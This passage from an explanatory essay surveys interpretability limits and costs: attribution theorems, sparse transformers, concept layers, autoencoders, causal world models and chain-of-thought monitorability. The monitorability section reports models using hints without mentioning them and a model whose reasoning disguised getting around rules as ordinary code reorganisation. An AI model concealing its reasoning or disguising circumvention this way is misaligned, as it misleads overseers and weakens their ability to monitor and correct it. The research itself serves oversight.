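sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no method that satisfies the two axioms can guarantee anything better.

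This result describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at telling whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. The plain gradient and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

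The theorem does not apply to some questions. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change in one input. For larger changes, someone can run the model again, so Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question and then querying the model repeatedly.

Model A is also an additive model with one curve, so complexity is not the problem. The applicant can quickly find the answer to their question in the whole curve, and that information is lost only when someone reduces the curve to one number.

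### Explanations shorter than the model

A longer explanation, such as the trees that Breiman's acquaintance fitted to his stock-picking networks, could preserve more. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) studies how accurate such imitations can be. He measures complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.

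Rao proves that any explanation clearly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation would itself be a short program that computes the model, so the model would be about as simple as the explanation.

That one input might never occur in practice, so the theorem is weaker than it sounds. The theorem matters most for hidden triggers. A short description of Casper and colleagues' classifier that left out only the smiley-face patch could be right about every ordinary test picture but wrong about pictures containing the patch, which are the dangerous ones.

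Rao also argues that for a completely random yes-or-no function, every simpler explanation is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This cannot be true for every explanation length his theorem covers, because an explanation that copies 60% of the function's answers and guesses the rest would be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs. His proof works for explanations up to about 18% as long as the full table of answers. In any case, trained models are not random functions, because they can predict new cases.

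An explanation can be simpler when it covers only a small region of a model's inputs. If a model's prediction changes by less than one percentage point among all applicants similar to the one in the first section, then "about 62%" describes the model accurately for all of them. That explanation is nearly useless, so being accurate and short is not enough to make an explanation useful.

The form of an explanation can also limit how much of a model's behavior it captures. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when a model's inputs are independent, adding up its partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary. No explanation that treats inputs separately can capture the remaining variation. Suppose two independent inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the model multiplies them. Each input's average effect is zero, so the best additive summary reproduces none of the model's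 variation. The limit does not hold when inputs are related, and on the paper's real datasets about half of the results from other explanation methods exceeded it.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the model's performance into the calculation. They consider explanations that are completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program could use them to recompute the model's output probabilities to any precision. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

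−log2 Q(y|x) + length of explanation ≥ C(y|x)

Here x is the input, y is the correct output, and Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives y. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. The left side is the length of a particular program that turns x into y. That program contains the explanation and a code that picks y out of the model's possible outputs, and the code is short when the model gives y a high probability. No program can be shorter than the shortest one, so the inequality follows.

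A complex task makes the right side large and good performance makes the first term small, so the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can understand and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. Developers already have a complete explanation of a model in its parameters, but it is certainly too long. A model with a billion parameters takes up about 16 billion bits, which would take a person about four years to read without stopping.

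The inequality does not prove that every complete explanation has to be that long. A program can always produce an answer by containing it, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of the answer. For a single chatbot reply, the inequality therefore cannot require an explanation much longer than the reply, which people can read. It could require a longer one for a large body of replies taken together, but nobody can compute how much longer. Suzuki and Wang accept that they cannot measure the complexity of real tasks. They treat high complexity as a hypothesis, supported by the fact that computers wrote poor text until very large models arrived.

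Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt about short explanations of complex systems can therefore be stated precisely, but has not yet been quantified. The inequality also doesn't establish how short an explanation could be if it could contain a few mistakes. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The laws on credit decisions do not call for this combination, since they require reasons for one decision rather than an explanation of the whole model.

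### Results about accuracy and results about explanations

| Result | What it implies about a trade-off with accuracy |
|---|---|
| The best interpretable model cannot beat the best model overall | Allows a trade-off, which appears when data are plentiful and no interpretable model is among the best |
| A smaller class has a lower estimation error | Denies that a trade-off is inevitable, especially when data are scarce |
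| Large Rashomon sets tend to contain simple models | Makes a trade-off unlikely for noisy tables, if the conditions hold |
| Short rules can be too hard to find | The cost is computing time |
| Attributions can be no better than guessing | Nothing, because it concerns explanations |
| Explanations simpler than the model are wrong somewhere | Nothing directly, because it concerns explanations |
| Good performance on complex tasks needs long exact explanations | Supports a trade-off for such tasks, of unknown size |

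The results about explanations still affect the choice between models. The theorem on attributions and Rao's theorem both limit how well a bank can explain a black box with SHAP or a small tree. Neither limits a bank that uses a readable additive model, because it can hand over the model itself, with every curve. This strengthens Rudin's case against explaining black boxes, but it does not show that a readable model will be accurate enough to replace one.

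## What legibility costs in large neural networks

Suzuki and Wang's inequality suggests that a very capable model may need a long explanation, but nobody can compute how long, or how much capability a more readable model would lose. Developers have therefore studied the question by experiment. They often give their results in units of computing power, but the figures aren't all comparable, because some measure the computing power needed to build a readable model and others measure how much an explanation leaves out.

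### Transformers with most of their weights missing

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass information between layers along many parallel channels. A weight is a parameter that sets how strongly one unit affects another. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost no weights are zero, so every neuron reads from and writes to every channel, and even a simple behaviour can involve a huge number of connections.

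Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which effectively removes those connections. After each training step, their program kept the weights largest in magnitude in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at the start and gradually fewer over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000.

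To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text in code. For each task, they removed as many neurons and channels as they could while the model still gave the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. They removed a unit by freezing it at its average activation. What remained was the model's circuit for that task. They then averaged the number of connections in the circuits across the tasks. A lower average means a more legible model.

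When a sparse and a dense model were equally good at predicting Python, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The circuit for closing quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that moves information from one place in the text to another, then uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

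Another circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, has a fault. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If the signal is 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for everything else, a flat list in ten tokens of text scores 0.1 and a nested list of the same length scores 0.2. But a nested list in 40 tokens scores 2/40, or 0.05, which looks like a flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the researchers had also learned something about models they could not read.

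When the researchers kept the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and easier to read but made the model worse at predicting code. Legibility and capability both improved when they kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the network larger. A larger network spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. The researchers have not kept circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and ordinary language models have billions.

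Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. Part of the gap comes from hardware, because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and one common chip does this about 16 times faster than any other kind of arithmetic. Better training methods could also narrow the gap, since many neurons in the sparse models end up doing nothing. But the researchers argue that even chips designed for sparse models could not fully close it, because the wiring needed to connect any number to any other takes up space. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

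The benefit is also less certain than the 16-fold figure suggests. The researchers worked out in detail how only three circuits operate. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find for someone who didn't already know the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports progress on this problem. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than in dense models. A developer would still have to work out how the weights combine.

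Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match an already trained dense model, with a translator between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the type of quotation mark represented in the sparse model's activations and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. If this works on larger models, users could keep the dense model and its performance, and only the people studying it would need the sparse one.

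### Language models with a layer of named concepts

A less demanding option is to make only one layer of the network readable. The concept bottleneck models for birds did this by predicting the species only from named features such as wing colour. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to text. Its models were competitive with black boxes at sorting texts into categories, and sometimes better.

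Generating text is harder because no list of concepts covers everything a writer might need. Some of the designs surveyed in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore add a second path for information the named concepts miss. This recovers accuracy, but a reader can't tell what the information on that path means.

The largest test of this approach so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Julius Adebayo, who led several of the experiments with planted faults, is one of its developers. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. Near the end of the network, the model expresses its activations as a sum of concepts, some named and some not, plus a remainder.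 The score it gives each possible word is then also a sum. With invented figures, the score for "insulin" might be

3.1 (diabetes) + 1.4 (doses of medicine) + 0.8 (unnamed concepts) + 0.2 (remainder) = 5.5

As with the additive loan model, these numbers are what the model actually computes at that stage. Removing the diabetes concept lowers the score to 2.4.

Guide Labs estimated the performance loss from its concept layer by training models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Madsen and colleagues report that the layer caused a small, fixed shift in the exponents that describe how the models scale, and conclude that the loss does not grow with model size. That conclusion is safest within the range they tested, because the effect of even a small change in an exponent can grow over further orders of magnitude. The concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters,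 and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would make up under 1% in the largest models.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. If the others averaged 60, Steerling-8B would score at least about 54. This comparison cannot isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because Steerling-8B also had less training and generates text differently, filling in missing words in blocks instead of always writing the next one. It also leaves out the work of labelling a trillion tokens, which an ordinary model does not need.

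Madsen and colleagues found that their measures of interpretability improved as the models grew; for example, larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. This result is encouraging, although the company chose the measures. The concept layer also explains only the last stage of the computation. A reader can see that the diabetes concept raised the score for "insulin", but not how the rest of the network decided that diabetes was relevant. The prototype networks for birds had the same limitation.

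### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Researchers can also leave a network as it is and explain it with a sparse autoencoder. They measure what the autoencoder loses by replacing the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and checking how much worse the network predicts text.

The increase in error is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers convert it into computing power. They know from many training runs how a model's error falls as they use more computing power to train it. Suppose one model has an error of 2.00 and another, trained with a tenth of the computing power, has an error of 2.24. If the rewritten activations raise the first model's error to 2.24, it predicts text only as well as the second.

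*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an earlier OpenAI paper led by Leo Gao, reports a result of about this size for GPT-4. When an autoencoder with 16 million components rewrote the activations at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

The autoencoder runs on a copy of GPT-4's activations, and the deployed model continues to use the originals, so users don't experience this loss in performance. The 10% figure therefore measures how much the explanation leaves out. GPT-4 uses information that the 16 million components don't capture, and removing that information cancels the benefit of most of its training.

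The figure would become an actual loss in prediction quality if a developer who wanted a complete explanation deployed the model with the rewritten activations in place. Everything passing through that layer would then go through the components, as it goes through the concept layer in Steerling-8B.

An average error also does not show which information is missing. It could be minor spelling details or the mechanism behind a rare, dangerous behaviour. Adding components usually reduces the error, but it also gives people more to understand, and some components may not stand for a concept. Even an accurate reconstruction might not help people find faults, since simple probes did about as well as sparse autoencoders in the tests described earlier.

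### Whether models write down what drives their answers

Many models already write a chain of thought to improve their answers, so this form of explanation seems to avoid these costs, but it can be incomplete. In the tests with planted hints, models often used a hint without mentioning it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that such tests mostly use simple questions and don't distinguish between a model that writes out its reasoning because it has to and one that only tends to. Using a simple hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down.

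When METR tested harder hints, which the models could not use without working through them in writing, the models almost always wrote the relevant steps. This suggests that written reasoning is most informative when a task is too difficult for the model to do without it. Reading the reasoning could therefore become less useful as models learn to do more without writing.

Google DeepMind researchers proposed two measures of how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model grades both. In October 2025, several leading models scored highly on these measures when tested on difficult benchmarks. The measures describe how models reason by default, so a high score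 does not show that a model couldn't hide its reasoning if it tried.

OpenAI tests monitorability more directly, using methods that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. Some tests change something, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change affected the answer. Others ask which steps the model took to solve a problem that has only a few possible solutions, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score is

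share of real cases the monitor detects × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything detects all the cheating but scores zero, because it clears no honest work.

Guan and colleagues found that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason at greater length. A developer can therefore make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with an equally capable smaller one that reasons for longer, but this takes more computation in total. For example, if the large model uses 10 units of computation per token and writes 200 tokens, it uses 2,000 units. If the small model uses 1 unit per token but needs 3,000 tokens to reach the same answer, it uses 3,000 units, or 50% more. Unlike the figure for GPT-4's autoencoder, this increase measures computation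 used to run the deployed model.

### The decline in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the model's reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol under ordinary conditions, in which nobody encouraged either model to hide anything.

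| What the monitor could read | GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, but closer when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often very short or empty, so the monitor had little to read. On several tests, most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length.

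On two tests, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. In one, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In the other, which used impossible programming tasks, Astra's reasoning tended to present a way around the rules as ordinary code reorganisation, while Sol's was more open about avoiding a restriction. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording necessarily deliberate, but it makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

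Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's. On two tests this was an improvement, because Astra's final answers mentioned the hint more often. But in another test, where the researchers had told both models to leak confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid the figures less skilfully.

Astra can also solve much harder problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave both models competition mathematics problems and made them answer immediately. The difficulty at which each model solved half the problems, expressed as a length of time, was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. It also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style, which people can generally follow despite more phrases with no clear meaning. The institute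 did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring activations.

These results don't show that Astra or Mythos 5.2 behaves worse than earlier models. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. But a developer who can see less of a model's reasoning has less evidence that such results will hold in new situations.

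### Which costs are avoidable

Training against a monitor can make a model's written reasoning less informative, which gives developers a reason to avoid it. Such training does not seem to explain the change in Astra's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. A related change is that Astra can better control what it writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI is quite confident that changes to the network's design did not cause this. That ability grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

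The decline therefore seems to be partly a choice about how much a model writes and partly a side effect of greater capability. If training has taught a model to be brief, a developer can probably get longer reasoning back by paying for more tokens. OpenAI already limits the problem, since it has no plans to offer Astra without written reasoning. Removing a model's ability to solve a half-hour problem silently is much harder to do without also making it worse at mathematics. Longer reasoning would not necessarily help with such problems, because a model that can reach its answer without the text can write text that omits how it got there.

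The conflict between legibility and performance could grow if models stop reasoning in words. Some experimental models reason in lists of numbers instead. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks the field will probably move to such models eventually, because numbers can carry much more information than words. Nobody could then monitor the reasoning by reading it, unless researchers found a way to translate it back. Developers who kept to written reasoning would give up whatever performance the new design offered. The team says it is unclear which of today's experimental models resemble the ones that might replace written reasoning, so the size of that loss is unknown.

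There is some evidence that the conflict between legibility and performance is avoidable for a network's internal parts. A neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars was well-known evidence that networks pack in more concepts than they have neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, argues that ordinary design problems caused such neurons. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. With the same network size and training data, 99 to 100% were easy to interpret once the network included later improvements, which developers had adopted to help deep layers learn better.

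If that result holds, much of what makes InceptionV1 hard to understand was an accident of its design and did not improve its performance. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, extends the argument to language models and reports that their neurons are predictable and have short descriptions. Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. Understanding each neuron is only a first step towards understanding a network. Gao and colleagues needed a day to explain how a handful of units in a small, sparse model count brackets, and a large language model has millions of neurons working together.

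## Tests of whether accurate models have learned causes

There is good evidence that models can predict accurately without representing what causes what. One argument that people don't need to understand large networks is that, with enough capacity and data, a model predicts well without this causal knowledge, so causal understanding is unnecessary. Whether accurate predictions are enough depends on what people use them for.

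### Predicting and intervening

Suppose a drug for a lung infection makes the infection slightly more dangerous, but nobody has tested it in a trial. Doctors believe that it helps and that very ill patients tolerate it badly, so they give it mostly to people with mild infections. The invented records of 2,000 patients look like this:

| Infection | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
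|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40 of 800 (5%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Severe | 50 of 200 (25%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| All patients | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 168 of 1,000 (16.8%) |

A model given only whether a patient takes the drug will predict a 9% risk of death with it and 16.8% without it. Both predictions are correct and will stay correct at any hospital with similar patients and prescribing. They are enough for an insurer to estimate next year's deaths.

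A hospital that wants to reduce deaths might decide to give everyone the drug, expecting 180 deaths among 2,000 patients. Instead, 5% of the 1,000 mild cases and 25% of the 1,000 severe cases would die, for a total of 300. By comparison, 258 die under the doctors' current habits, and 240 would die if nobody took the drug. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data was dangerous for the same reason.

Statisticians write the two quantities differently. P(death | drug) is the death rate among people who happen to take the drug, here 9%. P(death | do(drug)) is the rate if someone gives it to everybody:

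P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%

This calculation is valid only if nothing besides severity affects both who gets the drug and who dies. An analyst cannot confirm that from a model's test score, or use the score to decide which inputs to add. Adding severity would correct the advice, but adding a blood measurement that the drug changes might also improve the predictions while hiding part of the drug's harm.

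The statistician Galit Shmueli argued in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that explaining and predicting are different tasks that call for different variables and methods. She pointed out that when data are scarce or noisy, a model that omits a real cause can predict better than the correct model because its estimation error is lower. The drug model predicts new cases correctly, which was Breiman's test of a model, but it gets the direction of the drug's effect wrong.

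### A street map from taxi rides

The drug model is very simple, but a large network might have to learn how its subject works to predict it well. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi rides in Manhattan. They wrote each ride as an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One model learned from the shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. Almost every turn the models predicted was legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

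Legal moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map of the board. In a modified game of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board.

The researchers therefore compared pairs of routes that had reached the same intersection and were headed for the same destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same ways to continue after both routes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model scored 0.50.

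They also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. They collected its directions for 6,400 pairs of places and had a program fit streets to them, inventing a street only when no real one fit. The resulting map had flyovers and streets that ran east but were labelled north-west. When the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate, the program drew a map much closer to the real one, so random mistakes could not explain the strange streets.

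Finally, they forced the models to take detours by sometimes replacing a chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later examined the random-walk model's activations and found an accurate map. They averaged the activations for each intersection and used these averages to locate the taxi on new rides, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the correct turn from the new position in more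 than half of the trials.

The model made illegal turns because it lost track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections in the same small part of its activations, so on long, unfamiliar routes the signal for the true position weakens and signals for other intersections interfere with it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

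The shortest-path model's map was poor, with only 12.7% of intersections reaching the 90% mark. Vafa and colleagues' probe had located the taxi 91% of the time in this model, but busy intersections count for more in that average. This model is good evidence that near-perfect performance on one task does not require an accurate picture of the world behind it. The random-walk model shows that the tests can mislead, since its mistakes made it look as though it had no map.

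### Planetary orbits

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from ellipses, but it was Newton who explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G × m1 × m2 / r²

Here m1 and m2 are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn Newton's law of gravitation, which explains them. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions in new ones almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

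They then gave the model a new task, predicting the force on each planet. If the model already used something like Newton's law, a few examples should be enough. They trained it on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched the model's answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), which does not include distance. The same method recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method itself worked.

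Some of this failure came from the model's design. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from data which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this badly. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simpler orbits with ordinary numbers as coordinates, and added noise during training to make the models more stable. They then varied how many past positions each model could use.

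| Past positions available | How well probes recovered the ellipse (R²) | How well probes recovered the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

The model given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue it, as Kepler might have, while the model given two uses forces. The ellipse model predicted long-range motion more accurately because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between them by test score would therefore choose the model that does not use the forces causing the motion.

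The force model might do better if something disturbed the orbit. After a spacecraft fired its engine, for example, its last two positions would soon reflect its new speed, but an ellipse fitted to 100 positions would mix points from before and after the burn. Liu and colleagues expect mechanistic models to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they describe this as speculation.

### Board games and robust agents

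Board games provide some of the best evidence that models can learn the structure behind their data. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of moves in Othello without giving them the rules. Using probes, the researchers could read the state of the board from the models' activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match the new board.

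Vafa and colleagues ran the tests they had designed for the taxi routes on two of these Othello models. The model trained on artificially generated games did well and kept playing almost perfectly when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. The model trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts avoid most of the positions a game allows, just as the shortest routes avoid most of the ways through Manhattan. Training on random moves exposes a model to the results of choices an expert would not make, much as a randomised trial shows how a drug affects patients who would not normally get it.

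*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves mathematically that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, regardless of the agent's design or training. The proof shows how to work out the causal model from the agent's choices.

An invented example gives the idea. An AI system decides each evening whether to cover a farmer's crops. Covering them costs 1 and frost on uncovered crops costs 5, so it should cover them when the chance of frost is above 20%. Frost never occurs under cloud. Imagine that someone can control the clouds and tells the system what share of nights will be clear, but not which ones. If the system makes the best possible choices and starts covering the crops when that share passes 40%, then

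0.4 × P(frost | do(clear sky)) = 0.2

so making the sky clear must bring frost on half of the nights. Anyone who watches the system's choices can calculate this without looking inside it.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent knows what has changed in its environment.
- The changes include altering each relevant variable separately, and mixtures of such changes.
- The agent's decision does not affect those variables. Covering crops, for example, does not change the weather.
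- The best decision depends on the circumstances. If covering the crops cost nothing, the system could cover them every night and would not need to know anything about frost.

If the agent's decisions are good but not perfect, its causal model may be only approximate. The theorem does not cover a model that is accurate only under familiar conditions, so it is consistent with the results for the shortest-path taxi model. But it contradicts the idea that a system could handle every kind of change without learning causes.

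*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the argument to agents that can achieve many different goals requiring several steps. Such an agent must contain a model of how its environment responds to its actions, and an algorithm can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. Agents that pursue only the immediate result of each action are an exception, since even a perfect one does not need to learn how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Today's AI agents succeed at many tasks but not under every change in conditions, so these theorems suggest that they have at most partial causal knowledge. The theorems don't show which parts are missing.

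### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting, which people rely on, is one area where researchers can test whether accurate models have learned causes. Physics-based models calculate how the atmosphere moves, while AI models learn from about 40 years of past weather. The AI models need far less computing power and now match or beat the physics-based ones on most ordinary measures. Predicting a heatwave hotter than any in the training data is a harder test.

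*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared three leading AI models with HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based model. Zhang and colleagues counted a heat record whenever the temperature at a place exceeded the highest recorded there in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each place and time separately, and fewer cold and wind records. Most of the AI models beat HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES was more accurate on all three kinds of record at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors also grew as the weather went further past the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

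Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply that the comparison with physics-based models was unfair. The AI models had learned to minimise squared error, so each forecast was an average of the possible outcomes. If 38°C and 42°C are equally likely, the best forecast by that measure is 40°C. If the old record is 41°C, this forecast misses a record that had a 50% chance of happening. A single physics-based run doesn't average the outcomes, so it would predict a temperature near either 38°C or 42°C.

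Researchers compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on the forecast length. For two AI ensembles, the figures were 9–17% and 11–21%. The AI ensembles also missed fewer records at weather stations, though they still missed about half.

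*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year. All four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records, but the results for wind were mixed. For one of them, WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred, so it was mostly giving fewer false alarms. Its forecasts were 17.9% worse than the physics-based ones when temperatures passed the old heat record by more than two local standard deviations, but there were only 28 such cases. Looking only at cases where a record occurred also favours a system that predicts records too often, and the physics-based ensemble predicted about eight times as many records that large as occurred.

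Rankings also depend on which data researchers treat as the truth and how they score the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in one standard dataset and 795,818 in another, but only 317,268 appeared in both. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that HRES tends to score better when researchers select events that happened, and AI models tend to score better when false alarms count heavily, although all the models contain similar amounts of information. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI ensemble predicted tropical cyclones' positions better than the physics-based one for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds.

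The 2026 results are good evidence that AI models do not generally fail on record heat. They are weaker evidence that the models have learned the physics, because a local record can resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues addressed this problem by removing all strong tropical cyclones from an AI model's training data. The model still forecast ordinary weather about as well, but it could not accurately forecast the strongest storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model had some skill at forecasting them there, so it could generalize from one region to another but not from weak storms to strong ones. They tested an older model that gives single forecasts, and newer ensembles might do better.

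Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that accurate AI weather models also differ from the atmosphere in other ways. They trained a model to run backwards, and it reconstructed useful weather patterns up to 6.5 days into the past. A physics-based calculation fails badly at this because tiny errors grow extremely fast when time runs in reverse. The forecasting models also lacked the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of very small disturbances. As with the orbits, the more accurate predictor behaved less like the physical system. In a version of the Pangu-Weather model that moved forward one hour at a time instead of 24, small disturbances grew more realistically, but useful forecasts lasted only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

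Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that leaving out small, fast processes helps the models because they learn how those processes usually affect the large-scale weather without inheriting their rapid errors. Forecasters can benefit from this because forecasts do not change the weather. Predicting how much planting trees would cool a city's streets requires predicting the effect of an intervention, and none of these tests measured whether a model could do that.

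### Causes that people cannot read

A readable model can be wrong about causes, as the asthma rule showed. An additive model trained on the drug records without severity would clearly show that taking the drug lowered the predicted risk. This would accurately describe how the model makes predictions, but it would be a bad reason for the hospital to prescribe the drug.

A model can also contain correct knowledge of its world that nobody can read. The random-walk taxi model had an accurate map for more than two years before Beckmann and colleagues published it. They could find the model's map because they already had a complete map of Manhattan and knew the taxi's intersection at every step. Researchers who want to learn unknown causes from a model have no equivalent reference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own work has this limit, because a probe for force is useful only to someone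 who already has the concept of force.

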